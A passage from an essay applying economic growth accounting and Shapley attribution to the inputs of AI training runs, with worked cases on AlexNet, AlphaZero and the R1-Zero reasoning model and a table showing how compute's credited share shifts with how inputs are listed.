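Suppose better technology raises the output from the same labour and capital by 1 percent each year, capital earns a third of national income, and people keep investing the same share of output. Some of the extra output becomes new machines, which raise output again. In the simplest growth model, output per worker eventually grows by 1 / (1 − ⅓), or 1.5 percent a year.

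Ordinary growth accounting credits technology with 1 percentage point of this growth and capital with 0.5. In the 1970s, the economists Thomas Rymes and Charles Hulten argued for also tracing the capital back to what made it possible. Here, the extra capital exists only because technology improved, so technology gets the full 1.5 points. Both calculations are correct, since growth would have been 1 percent if technology had improved while capital per worker stayed the same, and zero if technology had not improved.

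Self-made training data, like a machine, is both an input and a product of other inputs. An analyst can list the data as an input to show what a training run depended on, or trace it back to the compute, human data, verifiers and algorithms that produced it to better explain why it existed. Adding the data and those earlier inputs together would count the same contribution twice.

Tracing also shows the contribution of algorithms, which the first set of accounts would hide. If a better search method halves the compute needed to produce equally good games, a developer can make twice as many games with the same computers. A list of inputs would show only that the amount of data had doubled. KataGo's 50-fold reduction in compute suggests that such effects can be large.

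The parallel has limits. Growth accounting gets its weights from wages and profits, assuming that markets pay each input roughly what it adds. A self-play game that never leaves the company has no comparable price. It is also hard to know how far back to trace the inputs, since people designed the chips and wrote the algorithms, so an analyst has to choose a stopping point and state it.

### AlexNet, AlphaZero and a reasoning model

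AlexNet has the first problem but not the second. Its compute and its 1.2 million labelled photographs worked together, so there is no uniquely right way to divide the credit between them. But compute could not have produced the labels in 2012, because a program able to label a million photographs correctly would already have solved the problem that AlexNet was meant to help solve. Freethink and Edge therefore have good reason to treat ImageNet as a separate and necessary input. The first row of invented scores fits this case, though its 45 and 55 are not measurements.

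The answer might be different today, when a developer can have an existing model label photographs. Those labels would still depend partly on people, because the labelling model learned from human examples.

For AlphaZero, the question is easy to answer if "data" means human games. The program used none, so compute gets all the credit. But the rules of chess were as necessary as compute, and the two would get 50 points each if credit were divided as in the example above. Only compute could be increased, since more computers could produce more games while the rules stayed fixed.

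The question "compute or data?" stops making sense if "data" includes the games that AlphaZero played against itself. Its training data for chess was 44 million of these games, and most of its compute went into generating them, so the contributions of compute and data can't be separated.

R1-Zero needed human text, compute, and questions with a verifier. It solved 15.6 percent of the AIME problems before reinforcement learning and 77.9 percent afterwards. We assume that it would have solved none without pretraining, and that it would have stayed at 15.6 percent if either the verifier or the compute for reinforcement learning had been missing. The Shapley formula then divides the 77.9 points as follows, depending on how we list the inputs.

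| Inputs on the list | Compute | Human text | Verifier and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model; reinforcement learning compute; verifier | 27% | Part of the pretrained model's 47% | 27% |
| Human text; all compute; verifier | 37% | 37% | 27% |
| Human text; pretraining compute; reinforcement learning compute; verifier | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The percentages are rounded. Compute's share ranges from 27 to 50 percent, even though the scores and assumptions are the same throughout. In the first row, the compute used for pretraining is counted as part of the pretrained model. In the last, compute is listed as two items, so its total is the sum of two shares. Someone could therefore make compute look more important just by splitting it into more items.

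The increase from 15.6 to 77.9 percent doesn't depend on the list. Given that starting model, those questions and that verifier, reinforcement learning produced the increase with roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of the compute used in pretraining. Without pretraining, the same number of rollouts would have contained almost no correct answers to learn from, so this result doesn't make reinforcement learning compute fifty times as valuable as pretraining compute.

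The assumption about the verifier is the least secure. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen model gained only 5 points more with accurate rewards than with false ones. That result didn't hold for other families of models, so a developer would have to run the same comparison on R1-Zero to find out how much of its 62.3-point gain came from the verifier.
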